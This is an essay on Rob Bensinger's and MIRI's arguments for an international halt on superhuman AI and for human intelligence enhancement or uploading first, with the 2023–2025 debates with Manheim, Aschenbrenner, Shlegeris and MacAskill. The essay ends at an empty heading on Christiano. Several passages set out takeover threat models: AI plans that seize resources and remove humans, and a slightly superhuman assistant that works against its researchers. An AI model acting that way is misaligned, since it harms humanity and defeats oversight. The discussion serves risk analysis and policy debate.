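# Rob Bensinger on halting AGI and enhancing human intelligence first

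## Before 2024: why Bensinger came to want decades of delay

The proposal is to stop developing AI that is smarter than people, use the time to make people smarter, and only then consider whether to build such an AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose leaders expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Rob Bensinger, one of MIRI's public voices, joined in 2013 and helps explain its research and strategy, according to his staff page, MIRI's *Rob Bensinger*. In *Announcing*, a MIRI newsletter from June 2026, Alana Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger (2026) urged readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt.

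Bensinger says on his Alignment Forum profile that his posts give his own views unless marked otherwise, though he and his employer "agree about an awful lot". He has often argued for the halt in his own name. The case for making people smarter comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they treat it as the most promising of several paths after a shutdown.

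Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including science. Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A halt, in MIRI's sense, is a stop to progress toward superintelligence that governments jointly enforce until someone can build it safely. Human intelligence enhancement is any biological or technical means of raising people's cognitive ability. One candidate is whole-brain emulation, or uploading, which means running a detailed copy of a particular person's brain on a computer.

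### The starting point in 2021

MIRI did not start out advocating a halt. In early September 2021, Yudkowsky took questions from mostly anonymous invitees in an online chat, and the transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, appears among Bensinger's posts. Yudkowsky said the outlook was grim for technical rather than social reasons. He expected whoever built AGI first to have a lead of between three months and two years. Aligning a system strong enough to stop everyone else would take longer, and by then competitors, hobbyists or intelligence agencies with stolen code would have their own AGI. When a participant objected that this sounded like a coordination failure, Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that shut down all progress in its computing industry, "but Earth was never going to go down that route".

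Yudkowsky was not keen on partial measures either. When someone suggested stirring up public fear of AI research, he asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" Another participant pointed out that public distaste had slowed the genetic manipulation of humans by much more than three months. Yudkowsky thought this was a bad precedent because the public had ended up not allowing any good forms of it either. Within three years, he was recommending human enhancement.

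Later that month, Yudkowsky estimated the effort required. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had proposed a scale of national commitment whose top levels were the Apollo programme, the First World War and the Second World War. Yudkowsky wrote that effort on the scale of the Second World War would begin to gain significant time, but that the world would end before anyone came near it. He later conceded that a lock on AI chips might need only First World War levels of cooperation, because all advanced chips depend on one supply chain, with a single manufacturer of the key lithography machines.

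Bensinger basically agreed with Yudkowsky's picture, but he complained about readers who took "very dire" to mean "hopeless". The practical hope in those months was still that somebody would solve alignment in time.

### The argument of April 2023

Bensinger set out his own reasons most fully in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, posted on April 18, 2023. It lists ten considerations, and he added that they need not all be true for the danger to be high.

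Bensinger's argument starts with AI that can match skilled humans across the hard sciences. He calls this "STEM-level AGI" to avoid arguing over whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, already counted as AGI. He expects such a system to surpass human scientists immediately or very soon. As a precedent he cites Go, where programs went from losing to weak professionals to being unbeatable within about a year. Evolution never selected human brains for physics or category theory, and people can barely multiply two smallish numbers in their heads. Software doesn't have the same limits on working memory, and it improves with more computing power. Training a system also takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains one can run many. Any one of these advantages might be enough to push AI past human scientists, so AI would stay at human level while society adjusted only if all of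 them failed.

The rest of Bensinger's argument depends on his claim that the danger lies in plans, by which he means any sequence of actions (including thoughts and written text) that pushes the world into a state that is very hard to reach. On this view, an AI could be dangerous without being self-aware or an "agent" in some murky sense, as many people suppose it would have to be. His example is a plan for whole-brain emulation, drawn at random from all the plans that could be written in some formal language, weighted by length. All that anyone knows about the plan is that carrying it out would produce fast-running emulations of human brains. Bensinger thinks that pressing the button to execute it would very probably kill everyone.

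Nobody wrote the plan, so no malice went into it. It is dangerous because emulating a brain is very hard, and a plan that succeeds will usually involve gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. It is also more likely to succeed if it gathers as many resources as possible and removes whatever might interfere. Human bodies are resources, as are the food, water and air that keep them alive. People might also interfere, since they could build a rival AI. Bensinger says this is true of the vast majority of ambitious plans, though not all.

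If uploading is the way to make people smarter, the obvious shortcut is to have an AI invent it. On this argument, that request would itself be lethal unless the AI were already aligned.

One reader of the essay objected that a hunter-gatherer who heard about airlines and microchip factories would also have assumed that nobody could build them without enslaving or killing whoever stood in the way. Another replied that people who build airlines depend on other people, whereas an unaligned AI would not. In the essay, Bensinger addresses the same worry by arguing that the impressive plans we know of are fairly weak and come from humans, who share most of their values and ways of thinking.

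Much therefore depends on whether trained AI systems resemble human planners. Bensinger thinks that machine learning is on course to produce something closer to the random draw than to the plans of "a civilization of human von Neumanns", after the mathematician John von Neumann. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and many internal processes can produce the same score. He doesn't think training on human writing solves this, because a system can predict people without being like them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being one. Human kindness depends on complicated machinery in the brain, and one would have to copy it in detail or invent a substitute that is safe for other reasons.

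Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, called this part of the essay "wildly wrong", citing work on the kinds of network that training tends to find. One reader replied in the comments that the work, if correct, showed only that training has a different bias than some people had assumed in which networks it picks from those that fit the data. Another cited experiments in which ordinary training produced much the same kind of network as trying random weights until one set happened to fit. A third thought that training's bias towards simple solutions affects how humanlike a system's thinking is, because it shapes the models of the world from which plans come. The dispute was not resolved. A network can be simple and fit human text very well without anyone knowing whether it reasons as people do. Bensinger had conceded in a footnote that neither random plans nor human geniuses are a particularly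 good approximation of such systems.

The rest of the essay is about how far alignment lags. Bensinger thought researchers had little better idea of how to align an AI than they'd had ten years earlier. He argued that secure software has always trailed far behind insecure software, even where nobody was racing. Developers also can't train an AI not to kill people by showing it real cases in which it did, and they can't look inside a system that is designing nanotechnology to check that it is thinking only about the task. Each difficulty seemed to him solvable on its own. He also allowed that researchers with unlimited time to think would find some solution, even though no concrete line of research looked adequate.

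Bensinger guessed in 2023 that STEM-level AGI could well be 5 or 15 years away and was probably not 50 or 150. As of December 2026, progress since then has made the nearer date, 2028, look more plausible. He wrote that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years off. Fifty years would not reassure him, because the bare minimum of alignment work could easily take longer.

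### The pause debate of September 2023

That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised the *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, a series of posts by people who mostly took the danger seriously but disagreed about whether to halt AI development. David Manheim, of the research group ALTER, wanted international oversight but saw no concrete proposal for a pause that he could support. He said that nobody had clear criteria for a pause, the necessary governments and companies had not agreed to one, and there was no reasonable way to monitor compliance.

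Bensinger replied that humanity is "radically unprepared on a technical level" and needs a long pause to build up a field of alignment research and find less opaque kinds of AI. He was flexible about the details of a proposal as long as it would stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI. He thought it obvious that a voluntary moratorium of some months would be good but insufficient. If the leading companies suspended work, that might allow years to negotiate an agreement that governments would enforce. He did not mind that this might give the lead to less careful developers. In his view, a careful company might avoid destroying the world itself, but it could not safely use its AGI to stop the others, so it would help no more by continuing than by closing down.

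He also thought it a mistake to withhold support from a policy because others had not yet backed it. That view has some merit in hindsight. By the autumn of 2026, MIRI could point to calls from AI chief executives and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger had already quoted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in favour of having the option to pause. However, an option to slow down is far short of a ban lasting decades.

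In the comments, Manheim feared that a short pause would make things worse. Companies would keep building data centres, curating data and improving their algorithms, then combine all of it in one jump when the pause ended, leaving researchers and governments less chance to react. Bensinger answered that if dangerous AI was three years away, there was no prospect of solving alignment in time, whether progress came smoothly or in jumps. A "global multi-decade pause" seemed to him a workable way to survive, and he would accept slightly worse odds on a plan he considered hopeless in exchange for slightly better odds on that pause.

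Manheim replied that if humanity had a 50 percent chance of controlling AI given three years of steady work, but only 10 percent given a two-year pause followed by eighteen hurried months, the pause would be a bad bet unless one was already about 99.95 percent sure of disaster. He did not see how anyone could be that sure. Bensinger, however, was counting on a further benefit, that a short pause might lead to a long one. Once that is included, the disagreement depends mostly on how bad the odds look to begin with. If a lasting halt would end well nine times in ten, then on Manheim's figures the short pause is worth it only if it has at least an even chance of turning into a lasting halt. If the odds without a lasting halt are instead 1 percent with steady work and 0.2 percent with the short pause, a chance of about one in a hundred is enough.

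Bensinger had answered that in April. He wrote that he was not certain of disaster, or he would not be trying to prevent it, but he denied that uncertainty by itself should move the estimated chance of disaster toward the middle. He quoted Yudkowsky, who compared the optimist's reasoning to giving a lottery ticket even odds "because either you win or you don't". Aryeh Englander, whose exchange with Yudkowsky he also reprinted, made the better objection: the doubt is partly about whether the lottery is the right comparison. Some informed people think a good outcome is not a narrow target, and giving their view any weight should lower the estimate. Yudkowsky replied that there will always be a chorus of optimists, however bad things are. That is true, but an outsider cannot tell from it which side is mistaken.

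Others opposed a pause even if it could be enforced. Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), argued that a world government strong enough to enforce one would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny". She also expected illegal laboratories and an exodus of the least cautious researchers to countries outside the agreement. Bensinger later defended the feasibility of a ban in a dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the US government to build superintelligence first. Bensinger wrote that Aschenbrenner's plan needs a bureaucracy to solve a string of unsolved scientific problems in a few years, whereas a ban needs governments to agree to prohibit something, which they do all the time. This comparison supports his view that a ban would be easier, but it does not address Belrose's worry that enforcement would lead to tyranny.

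The harder problem was making a halt last. Scott Alexander, reviewing the debate that October in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, put Bensinger among the defenders of a total stop and doubted that one could be sustained. He argued that governments can control supercomputers, but chips get better every year and training methods need fewer of them, so eventually a laptop will be enough to train advanced AI. Governments would then have to restrict ever weaker machines or give up. Starting from a forecast of 2040 for transformative AI, he estimated that severely restricting everyone's computing power could delay it until 2070 at the latest. He also thought that without AI, civilisation would more likely than not collapse or go badly downhill within a century. The only other technology he knew of that could change its course was genetic enhancement, which he considered even easier to ban.

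Bensinger was asking for roughly thirty years, and by his own account that might not be enough. In a follow-up to his April essay, he considered a scenario in which public panic delayed superintelligence from 2035 to 2055, and he still very much expected catastrophe. A delay of that length helps only if the work done during it goes much better than alignment research had gone so far. In 2023 he hoped for a bigger field and more transparent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to think that the researchers themselves would have to be smarter.

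## 2024: MIRI calls for a halt and names uploading and enhancement as the way forward

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that the institute would put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that it made this change because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to hold back frontier AI "for a very long time".

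Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. During 2023, readers had taken Yudkowsky's call in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs more seriously than MIRI expected, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. There wasn't much time to use this opportunity. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years.

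MIRI wanted the halt to last until humanity understood smarter-than-human AI far better and could keep it out of the hands of malicious or careless people. If governments weren't ready to halt, MIRI asked them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt later. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's, dissented from the institute's new priorities in the announcement itself. She thought MIRI was best at research, and that technical arguments aimed at government scientists and laboratory leaders would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

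In a footnote, Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but that regulators might have trouble telling when it was safe to proceed. Soares had proposed that researchers avoid this problem by giving up on building AGI from scratch and working on whole-brain emulation or human cognitive enhancement instead. The risks would be far lower, and it would be much clearer whether the work had succeeded.

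People at MIRI had varying degrees of hope for this idea. According to Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability" and should instead pursue cognitive enhancement ("e.g., via uploading"), then have "smarter (trans)humans figure out alignment". Bourgon thanked Bensinger for his thoughts on the draft but attributed this view only to Soares and Yudkowsky.

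MIRI's leaders had named enhancement as a way forward, but the institute did not plan to pursue it itself. When a reader asked whether MIRI would help explore neglected methods of enhancement, it replied that it would be interested to hear about them, but that encouraging others would probably make more sense than working on them directly.

MIRI's plans for persuading people did not include enhancement either. In a follow-up on its communications strategy for 2024, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It wanted to reach policymakers, their advisers (especially those with a background in national security) and the general public. It had decided to be blunt because it expected ordinary political bargaining to weaken any proposal until it was useless. It repeated that humanity should build smarter-than-human systems someday,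 once it knows how to do so safely, but did not explain how humanity would learn this.

### Why more time might not be enough

In the 2023 pause debate, Bensinger had asked for decades to build up alignment research. Yudkowsky had by then stopped believing that decades would be enough. In *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get to alignment*, a short post on Twitter, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would fail without intelligence augmentation first, because present-day civilisation and its academic bureaucracy cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work.

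If he is right, a bigger, better-funded field would produce more papers, but nobody could pick out the ones that matter. Governments might even end the halt because of a solution that does not work. Enhancement would therefore have to happen before the halt could safely end, and would not just be a good use of the time.

Soares had lost hope for a different reason, which was that almost nobody was working on the hard parts of alignment. In the discussion of the new strategy, someone from MIRI pointed out that Soares had never called alignment extraordinarily difficult. He considered it a fairly normal problem of mastering a scientific field, except that people would probably have to master it before they spent much time working with real AGI. If he is right, ordinary researchers might achieve a good deal during a long halt, provided they worked on the right things, and it is less obvious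 why humanity should wait until people are smarter before trying.

Another reader thought the case against ordinary researchers was weak because perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. A field can look stuck for a long time and then move quickly. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they all believed in absolute rest, and then Einstein dropped that assumption. It is a fair point that the lack of progress so far is weak evidence, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's worry about bogus work, since somebody would still have to recognise the right idea.

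Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, argued that if institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work, policymakers can't tell whether Yudkowsky is right about how hard alignment is either. He asked why MIRI would rest its whole case on that claim. He suggested giving other reasons to slow down too, such as that people are not yet wise enough to have godlike powers even if alignment succeeds. He also worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment seemed to make progress over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real.

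MIRI replied that policymakers do not need to judge the hardest question, because they can find out fairly easily that alignment is unsolved, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that leading figures in the field see a serious chance of failure. MIRI said it would keep stating what it believed, and that people should trust it less if its predictions proved wrong. It didn't want to dwell on people misusing superintelligence, because it thought nobody could control the first such systems, and because warnings about bad actors tempt governments to build it first.

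That is a good defence of the halt but a weaker one of enhancement. A minister who knows only that the problem is unsolved has reason to stop AI development, but no reason to think that thirty years of well-funded research would fail. The minister would have to take Yudkowsky's word for that. In the comments on the communications strategy, one critic complained that MIRI's researchers seldom make predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Another reader answered that climate scientists can forecast the year 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. A third pointed out that such forecasts nearly always imply something about 2040 and 2070 too.

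Wei Dai had urged enhancement on MIRI as early as 2011, when, as he remembered it, MIRI was overconfident that it could build and align an AI quickly. He now suspected MIRI of being overconfident in the other direction. He estimated about a 50 percent chance of doom from failed alignment and, if alignment succeeded, another 50 percent chance of losing most of the future's potential value in some other way. Together these make a roughly 75 percent chance of a very bad outcome, which he thought more than enough to justify a pause.

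### Bensinger's own position in 2024

Bensinger's longest public argument that year was with Leopold Aschenbrenner, over the halt. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a long report in June, *Situational Awareness*, that predicted a race with China. In his *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Bensinger agreed that world-threatening AI might be only a few years away and praised the report for saying so plainly. He thought it was wrong about whether anyone could control such AI. He saw superintelligence as a doomsday device that would kill everyone, including its owner, so a country would gain nothing by building it first.

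He wanted the United States to lead an international alliance to prohibit smarter-than-human AI. Governments that were not yet convinced could begin by confining frontier development to a limited number of jointly monitored computing clusters, so that a shutdown would be possible later. The same rules would apply to every signatory, with no exceptions for governments. People could still rent chips in these clusters.

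Bensinger argued that Aschenbrenner's plan required more of officials than a ban would and also depended on luck. Even a government that did everything right could fail if superintelligence took less computing power than expected, because others would then catch up too soon.

Some commenters saw a prisoner's dilemma. One imagined a government that puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent. If its rival is going to build superintelligence anyway, abstaining does not remove that risk, and in the other 80 percent of cases the rival ends up ruling the world, so the government builds it too. This reasoning holds only if the rival cannot be stopped or persuaded. Bensinger thought China's leaders had remarkably little appetite for AGI and would be more worried than excited by a race. His argument is strongest if a government believes that extinction is close to certain. If it puts the chance at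 20 percent, much depends on whether it can verify that the other side has stopped.

Enhancement came up only in the comments on the response. A reader warned that if governments closed off the large computing clusters, developers would look for algorithms that needed only modest hardware, and prohibition might fail as the war on drugs had. The unsigned reply is evidently Bensinger's, since it defends his proposal and is written on MIRI's behalf. He agreed that a pause was not a permanent solution, but thought it might gain "quite a few decades" with luck and good laws. He therefore supported work on human enhancement and, "plausibly", on AI alignment in parallel with an international pause. In a further comment he wrote that "AI pause + some form of cognitive enhancement" should be a top priority, as should finding other paths to a good future.

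Bensinger backed enhancement in 2024, but more loosely than Soares and Yudkowsky, and he named no method. The reason he gave was that a halt will not last forever. He was willing to see alignment research continue in the meantime, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt it yet.

Bensinger's April 2024 essay *When is a mind me?* discusses uploading, but its subject is personal identity. He thinks someone who expects to be uploaded tomorrow should care about the upload as they would about their own future biological self. If two brain states are alike and have the same past and future, he thinks no further fact outside the brain could decide which of them is really you. He also thinks a person about to be copied should expect both experiences, in the sense that each copy will remember having been the original.

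Several readers were not persuaded. One objected that rejecting souls doesn't prove that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Another said that the computer running any working upload might save time by replacing a group of simulated neurons with a smaller network that gives the same outputs. If it did this often enough, the result could be something like a chatbot that claims to be conscious but is not. A reply conceded that people will eventually need a proper theory of consciousness to know which enhancements are safe in this respect. These objections bear on whether anyone should volunteer to be uploaded, particularly if the scan destroys the brain, but they don't settle whether to upload people in order to solve alignment.

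### What an upload would take

An upload begins with a scan that records the brain's structure in enough detail for a computer to reproduce its workings. The scan might destroy the brain or leave it intact. Alternatively, surgeons might replace the brain bit by bit with artificial parts. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many.

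A wiring diagram is also not enough to run a mind. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a survey of ways to make people much smarter, says that scientists have some grasp of what happens in a neuron within a second but know very little about processes that take longer than about five seconds, which are necessary for the kind of thinking that matters here. Most people who work on emulation leave these slow processes aside because they have enough other problems. It would also be extremely expensive to test whether a whole emulation worked, and it is often unclear what a single component should output.

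Most readers of MIRI's strategy update thought uploading was many decades away, but expected dangerous AI within years. One compared two prediction markets and concluded that uploading was the likeliest way for AGI to go well, but was very unlikely to arrive before AGI. The first conclusion overstates the market's support for uploading. The market's leading answer was that the world would hold off powerful AGI long enough to develop "human intelligence augmentation, uploading, or some other pathway", so traders were betting at least as much on the halt as on uploading.

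Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, thought that enhancement in general could help with alignment if it came at scale before AGI, but that enhanced people could not keep up with AGI for more than a few weeks or months. An effective halt removes the need to keep up, but it has to last for as long as uploading takes, plus however long the uploads need. "Many decades" is already about as much time as Bensinger hoped a pause would provide.

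AI might shorten the wait. One reader suggested stopping just before AI became dangerous and using the last permitted systems for neuroscience, perhaps systems with superhuman ability in that field alone. A later halt would let these systems help more, but it would also raise the risk of stopping too late. Bensinger's 2023 argument about emulation plans also applies here: a system that could work out all of uploading by itself could probably do a great deal else.

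### Whether uploading would be safe

If uploading works, an upload that ran a hundred times faster than a brain would do fifty years' work in six months, and its owners could copy it. But Yudkowsky thinks fifty years of work by people as they are now would not be enough, so speed and numbers alone don't solve his problem. Somebody would have to make the upload smarter than the person it came from, and it might then stop being reliably human. The survey of amplification methods rates the risk of producing a humanlike mind with distorted values as much higher for emulation than for other approaches.

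One critic argued that even the nicest person alive could wipe out everyone else by accident if uploaded, raised to superintelligence and left to run for millions of subjective years, for example through a physics experiment that went wrong. Another reader proposed uploading many people with a range of values and temperaments, and augmenting them all slowly so that nobody gained much power over the rest. The critic doubted that ordinary humans could control the uploads if the uploads gained more computing power. The other reader replied that such capable minds should also be far better at avoiding mistakes, and that anyone who had given up hope even in uploads should give up hope in alignment altogether.

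If the uploads' job is to solve alignment under supervision and then stop, the plan requires far less than millions of years at superhuman ability. Running several uploads at limited speed looks much safer than running a single genius without limits. But it takes longer, and someone has to enforce the limits on speed and computing power while the halt on AI is still in force.

The uploads would also need protection from us. Whoever owns the server has absolute power over the person running on it, and could copy, alter or torture that person without anyone outside noticing. Encryption might help, but it would slow the upload down. The reader who raised this concern expected cheap, centralised server farms to prevail, with about the security that credit card numbers have today, so he preferred biological enhancement.

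The most awkward objection is that research on whole brain emulation could do harm before anyone succeeds. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a finished emulation would be very helpful, since it could improve itself and perhaps keep AGI from killing everyone. But it argues that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the problems would be quite bad, and that a research programme that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish. Extracting some of the brain's abilities is easier than reproducing a whole person. For example, according to a comment under *We have to Upgrade*, researchers who worked out the algorithms of cortical columns, small repeating units of the brain's outer layer, could use them to build AGI before anyone had emulated a brain.

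This conflicts with a proposal from one reader of MIRI's update, who wanted to build up the field of uploading research immediately so that trained people would be ready when a halt began. A permanent halt would leave time to start from nothing, but he expected a limited or fragile one, in which every year would matter. Yet before a halt, AI companies are free to use whatever the neuroscientists discover. During a fragile halt, better algorithms would let a developer manage without the large computing clusters that governments are watching. Early work on scanning would probably help AI developers less than work on how the brain computes, but emulation needs both.

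## 2025: The argument that smarter humans, not AI, should solve alignment

In February 2025 MIRI published *The Problem*, a long statement of its position, on its website, and in August it reposted it on the forum LessWrong. Bensinger was the main writer, and his colleague Mitchell Howe made major contributions. Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it, so it gives the institute's view and not only Bensinger's. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments soon take aggressive action.

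MIRI could "easily see it taking multiple generations of researchers" to learn how to align a superintelligence, and it thought the world was extremely unlikely to have that long. It did not expect money to solve the problem either. A well-funded crash programme would need experts who could recognise a proposal that would get everyone killed, and who had the authority to reject every proposal if all of them were bad. The organisers would need the same expertise to pick these experts out from a crowd of people with strong incentives to lie, to themselves and to regulators, about how promising their favourite ideas were. MIRI thought there weren't enough such experts. It also had little faith in the AI companies. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence and admitted that existing methods would not scale to it, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

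MIRI therefore called for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it can be built without destroying humanity. The first step would be the "off switch" MIRI had proposed in 2024, which it now described in more detail. Governments would identify the developers, track the hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settle in advance who could order a shutdown and how. MIRI hoped that people who did not want a full ban would also support the off switch, because it would help with smaller accidents, such as bots spreading false information during an epidemic.

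*The Problem* never mentions making people smarter. A wait of several generations would leave time for enhancement, but also for training a great many ordinary researchers. MIRI expects a crash programme to fail because there are too few experts "right now", a shortage that teaching might ease. Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic, since he thinks present-day civilisation cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work at all.

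Bensinger's own comments fit the milder version. In *All of RobBensinger's Comments + Replies* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that some people should keep working on alignment, since the options look gloomy enough that humanity should pursue several at once. But he thought alignment work was too unlikely to succeed in the near future for anyone to base their plans on it.

### The case for smarter humans

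The fuller case for enhancement is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. The page has no byline and does not credit Bensinger. Its "we" refers to Yudkowsky and Soares, so the argument is theirs, although other people helped write parts of the site.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is solvable, but that people are nowhere close to solving it. They also think that present-day researchers' belief that they have a solution is poor evidence that they do. They compare this to alchemy. Believing that you have discovered how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from actually knowing how, which takes nuclear physics, but the alchemists could not tell the difference and were reliably fooled. Scientists still cling to pet theories until experiments force them to let go, and some don't let go even then.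 Humanity usually survives such mistakes, as it survived the alchemists', but a mistake about superintelligence might kill everybody.

Some people need less correction than others. Einstein, for example, worked out general relativity from faint hints in the evidence, long before anyone could test it with clocks in orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann might begin to notice and correct their own flaws, such as rationalising. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident in a new field, and the ideas they expected to work would work.

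The argument depends most on people knowing when they are right, and it is doubtful how closely that ability follows intelligence. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, and Einstein spent his last decades on a unified theory that did not work. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that this is why they want people beyond that level. But if the cleverest people in history were fooled about as readily as others outside the areas they knew well, more intelligence may not help much. An enhancement program would probably also have to select for self-criticism, and it is far from clear how anyone would do that.

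Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned" because the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and somewhat smarter people would have much the same brains and emotions. Enhanced humans would not need to be superintelligent themselves, only smart enough to design a superintelligence whose workings they understood, whereas present methods grow one that nobody understands. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that any such group might be tempted to seize power, but they think the risk is manageable if its members are visibly altruistic from the start, grow smarter only slowly, and work in an institution that gives them good incentives. Critics have doubted that enhanced people would keep ordinary values, but such people still look much safer than an AI whose motives nobody can inspect.

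Yudkowsky and Soares say it remains very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they urge humanity to explore other paths as well. They have spoken to biotechnology researchers who see promising approaches in the near term, but say that they themselves are not experts. They are more confident that the plan deserves more investment than it gets.

Human enhancement also cannot work as a plan while AI development continues. Even if AI too weak to be dangerous helped doctors raise some people's intelligence well past Einstein's, those people probably couldn't solve alignment under the pressure of a race. Yudkowsky and Soares envision many enhanced researchers working for years or decades, and they deny that such a group could win a six-year race against the AI industry. AI companies therefore have to stop first. People who dislike enhancement can still join Yudkowsky and Soares in calling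 for that halt, and argue later about whether governments should ban enhancement or pay for it.

### Letting AI do the work

The main rival plan is to let AI do the research. Developers would use a still-controllable AI, roughly as capable as a human, to help align a slightly stronger one, then use both to align the next, and so on up to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares understand why a researcher who doesn't feel up to a problem would turn to a tool that might be. But they argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best humans must already be smart enough to be dangerous. They add that since nobody knows what a correct solution looks like, nobody can train an AI specifically to find one or check its answer.

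Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued for using AI labour in the comments on *The Problem*. He thought MIRI had written as though AI would leap past human ability almost at once. He argued that if systems about as good as people exist for several years first, everyone will see that AI is hugely important, and researchers can study how such systems go wrong and use them to work on alignment and guard against stronger ones. He still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 percent, but he thought three years with such systems made a takeover roughly a third as likely as it would otherwise be.

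One of the essay's defenders replied with an analogy. Someone raising a dragon in a city can learn a lot while it is small, but once it is big enough to burn the city down, those lessons have to work the first time, whether it took a day or a decade to grow. This is a good argument against relying on tests of weak AI systems. It is a weaker argument against using AI labour, because many capable assistants working for ten years might produce a theory of how powerful systems behave.

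Shlegeris made a related complaint about the book in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He was quite sympathetic to the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, but he objected that Yudkowsky and Soares often leave out the condition about techniques. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reviews of the book in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answered that Shlegeris did not specify what would change before superintelligence arrived. Under the AI-labour plan, however, the techniques would change, because the AI assistants would invent better ones. Supporters of the two plans disagree about whether that can happen in time.

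#### The exchange with MacAskill

In a short review of the book on Twitter in 2025, William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, argued that Yudkowsky and Soares had skipped the crucial period between AI of roughly human ability and strong superintelligence. During that period, he thought, "potentially vast quantities of AI labour" could help align each new generation. He considered current systems imperfectly aligned, but not catastrophically so. He thought the book's proposal to stop companies from pressing ahead was extremely unlikely to happen, possibly harmful if done badly, and a distraction from more concrete work.

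Bensinger replied at length in his own name. He took MacAskill to be more or less asking governments not to intervene. As he read it, MacAskill's plan needed alignment to be fairly easy, progress to stay gradual, the careful companies to make no important mistakes, the careless ones to behave or be stopped, and whoever ended up with superintelligence to use it well. Bensinger thought it hard to be more than 90 percent sure of all that, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin, a risk people would accept on a family flight only if they had no other way out of a war zone.

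He also argued that gradual progress doesn't remove the danger. A general who gets only one new soldier a day will still eventually have enough to stage a successful coup, and his good behaviour before then is weak evidence about what he will do once he can.

Bensinger discussed using AI to solve alignment by paraphrasing a conversation with a MIRI colleague, mixing in his own views. In this account, if developers race ahead, humans and weak AI together will make "basically none" of the necessary progress, because alignment needs a new and deep understanding of how intelligence works. A slightly superhuman AI would admit that it was stumped too, lead researchers visibly nowhere, be confidently wrong and lead them to disaster, or realise that helping was not in its interest and then refuse or work against them.

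In a conversation that Bensinger later published, Shlegeris told him that he had thought this account of MacAskill was "a ridiculous straw man". As Shlegeris understood him, MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5 percent, thought that was far too great a risk, and considered the AI companies reckless. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disliked the review but thought Bensinger had inferred too much from one paragraph of it.

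MacAskill confirmed that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He said he had worded the passage about regulation badly, and that having the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. He wanted an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Bensinger added a note to the top of his post admitting that he had been overconfident. He also thought that MacAskill had been cagey and that most readers would have read the review as he had.

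The critics were right that Bensinger had inferred a whole outlook from MacAskill's dismissal of one proposal. But the two still disagreed. MacAskill leaned toward thinking that faster AI progress at that point was mildly good, partly because it would spread the later acceleration over a longer period and wake society up earlier. He also asked how anyone could be so confident that all the work done before superintelligence, with help from near-human AI, would be insufficient, and that only a global moratorium would make a difference. Bensinger's four possibilities are an answer to that question, but they are his guesses about systems that did not yet exist. He offered MacAskill a halt as the alternative and did not mention smarter humans.

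#### Christiano's version in 2026

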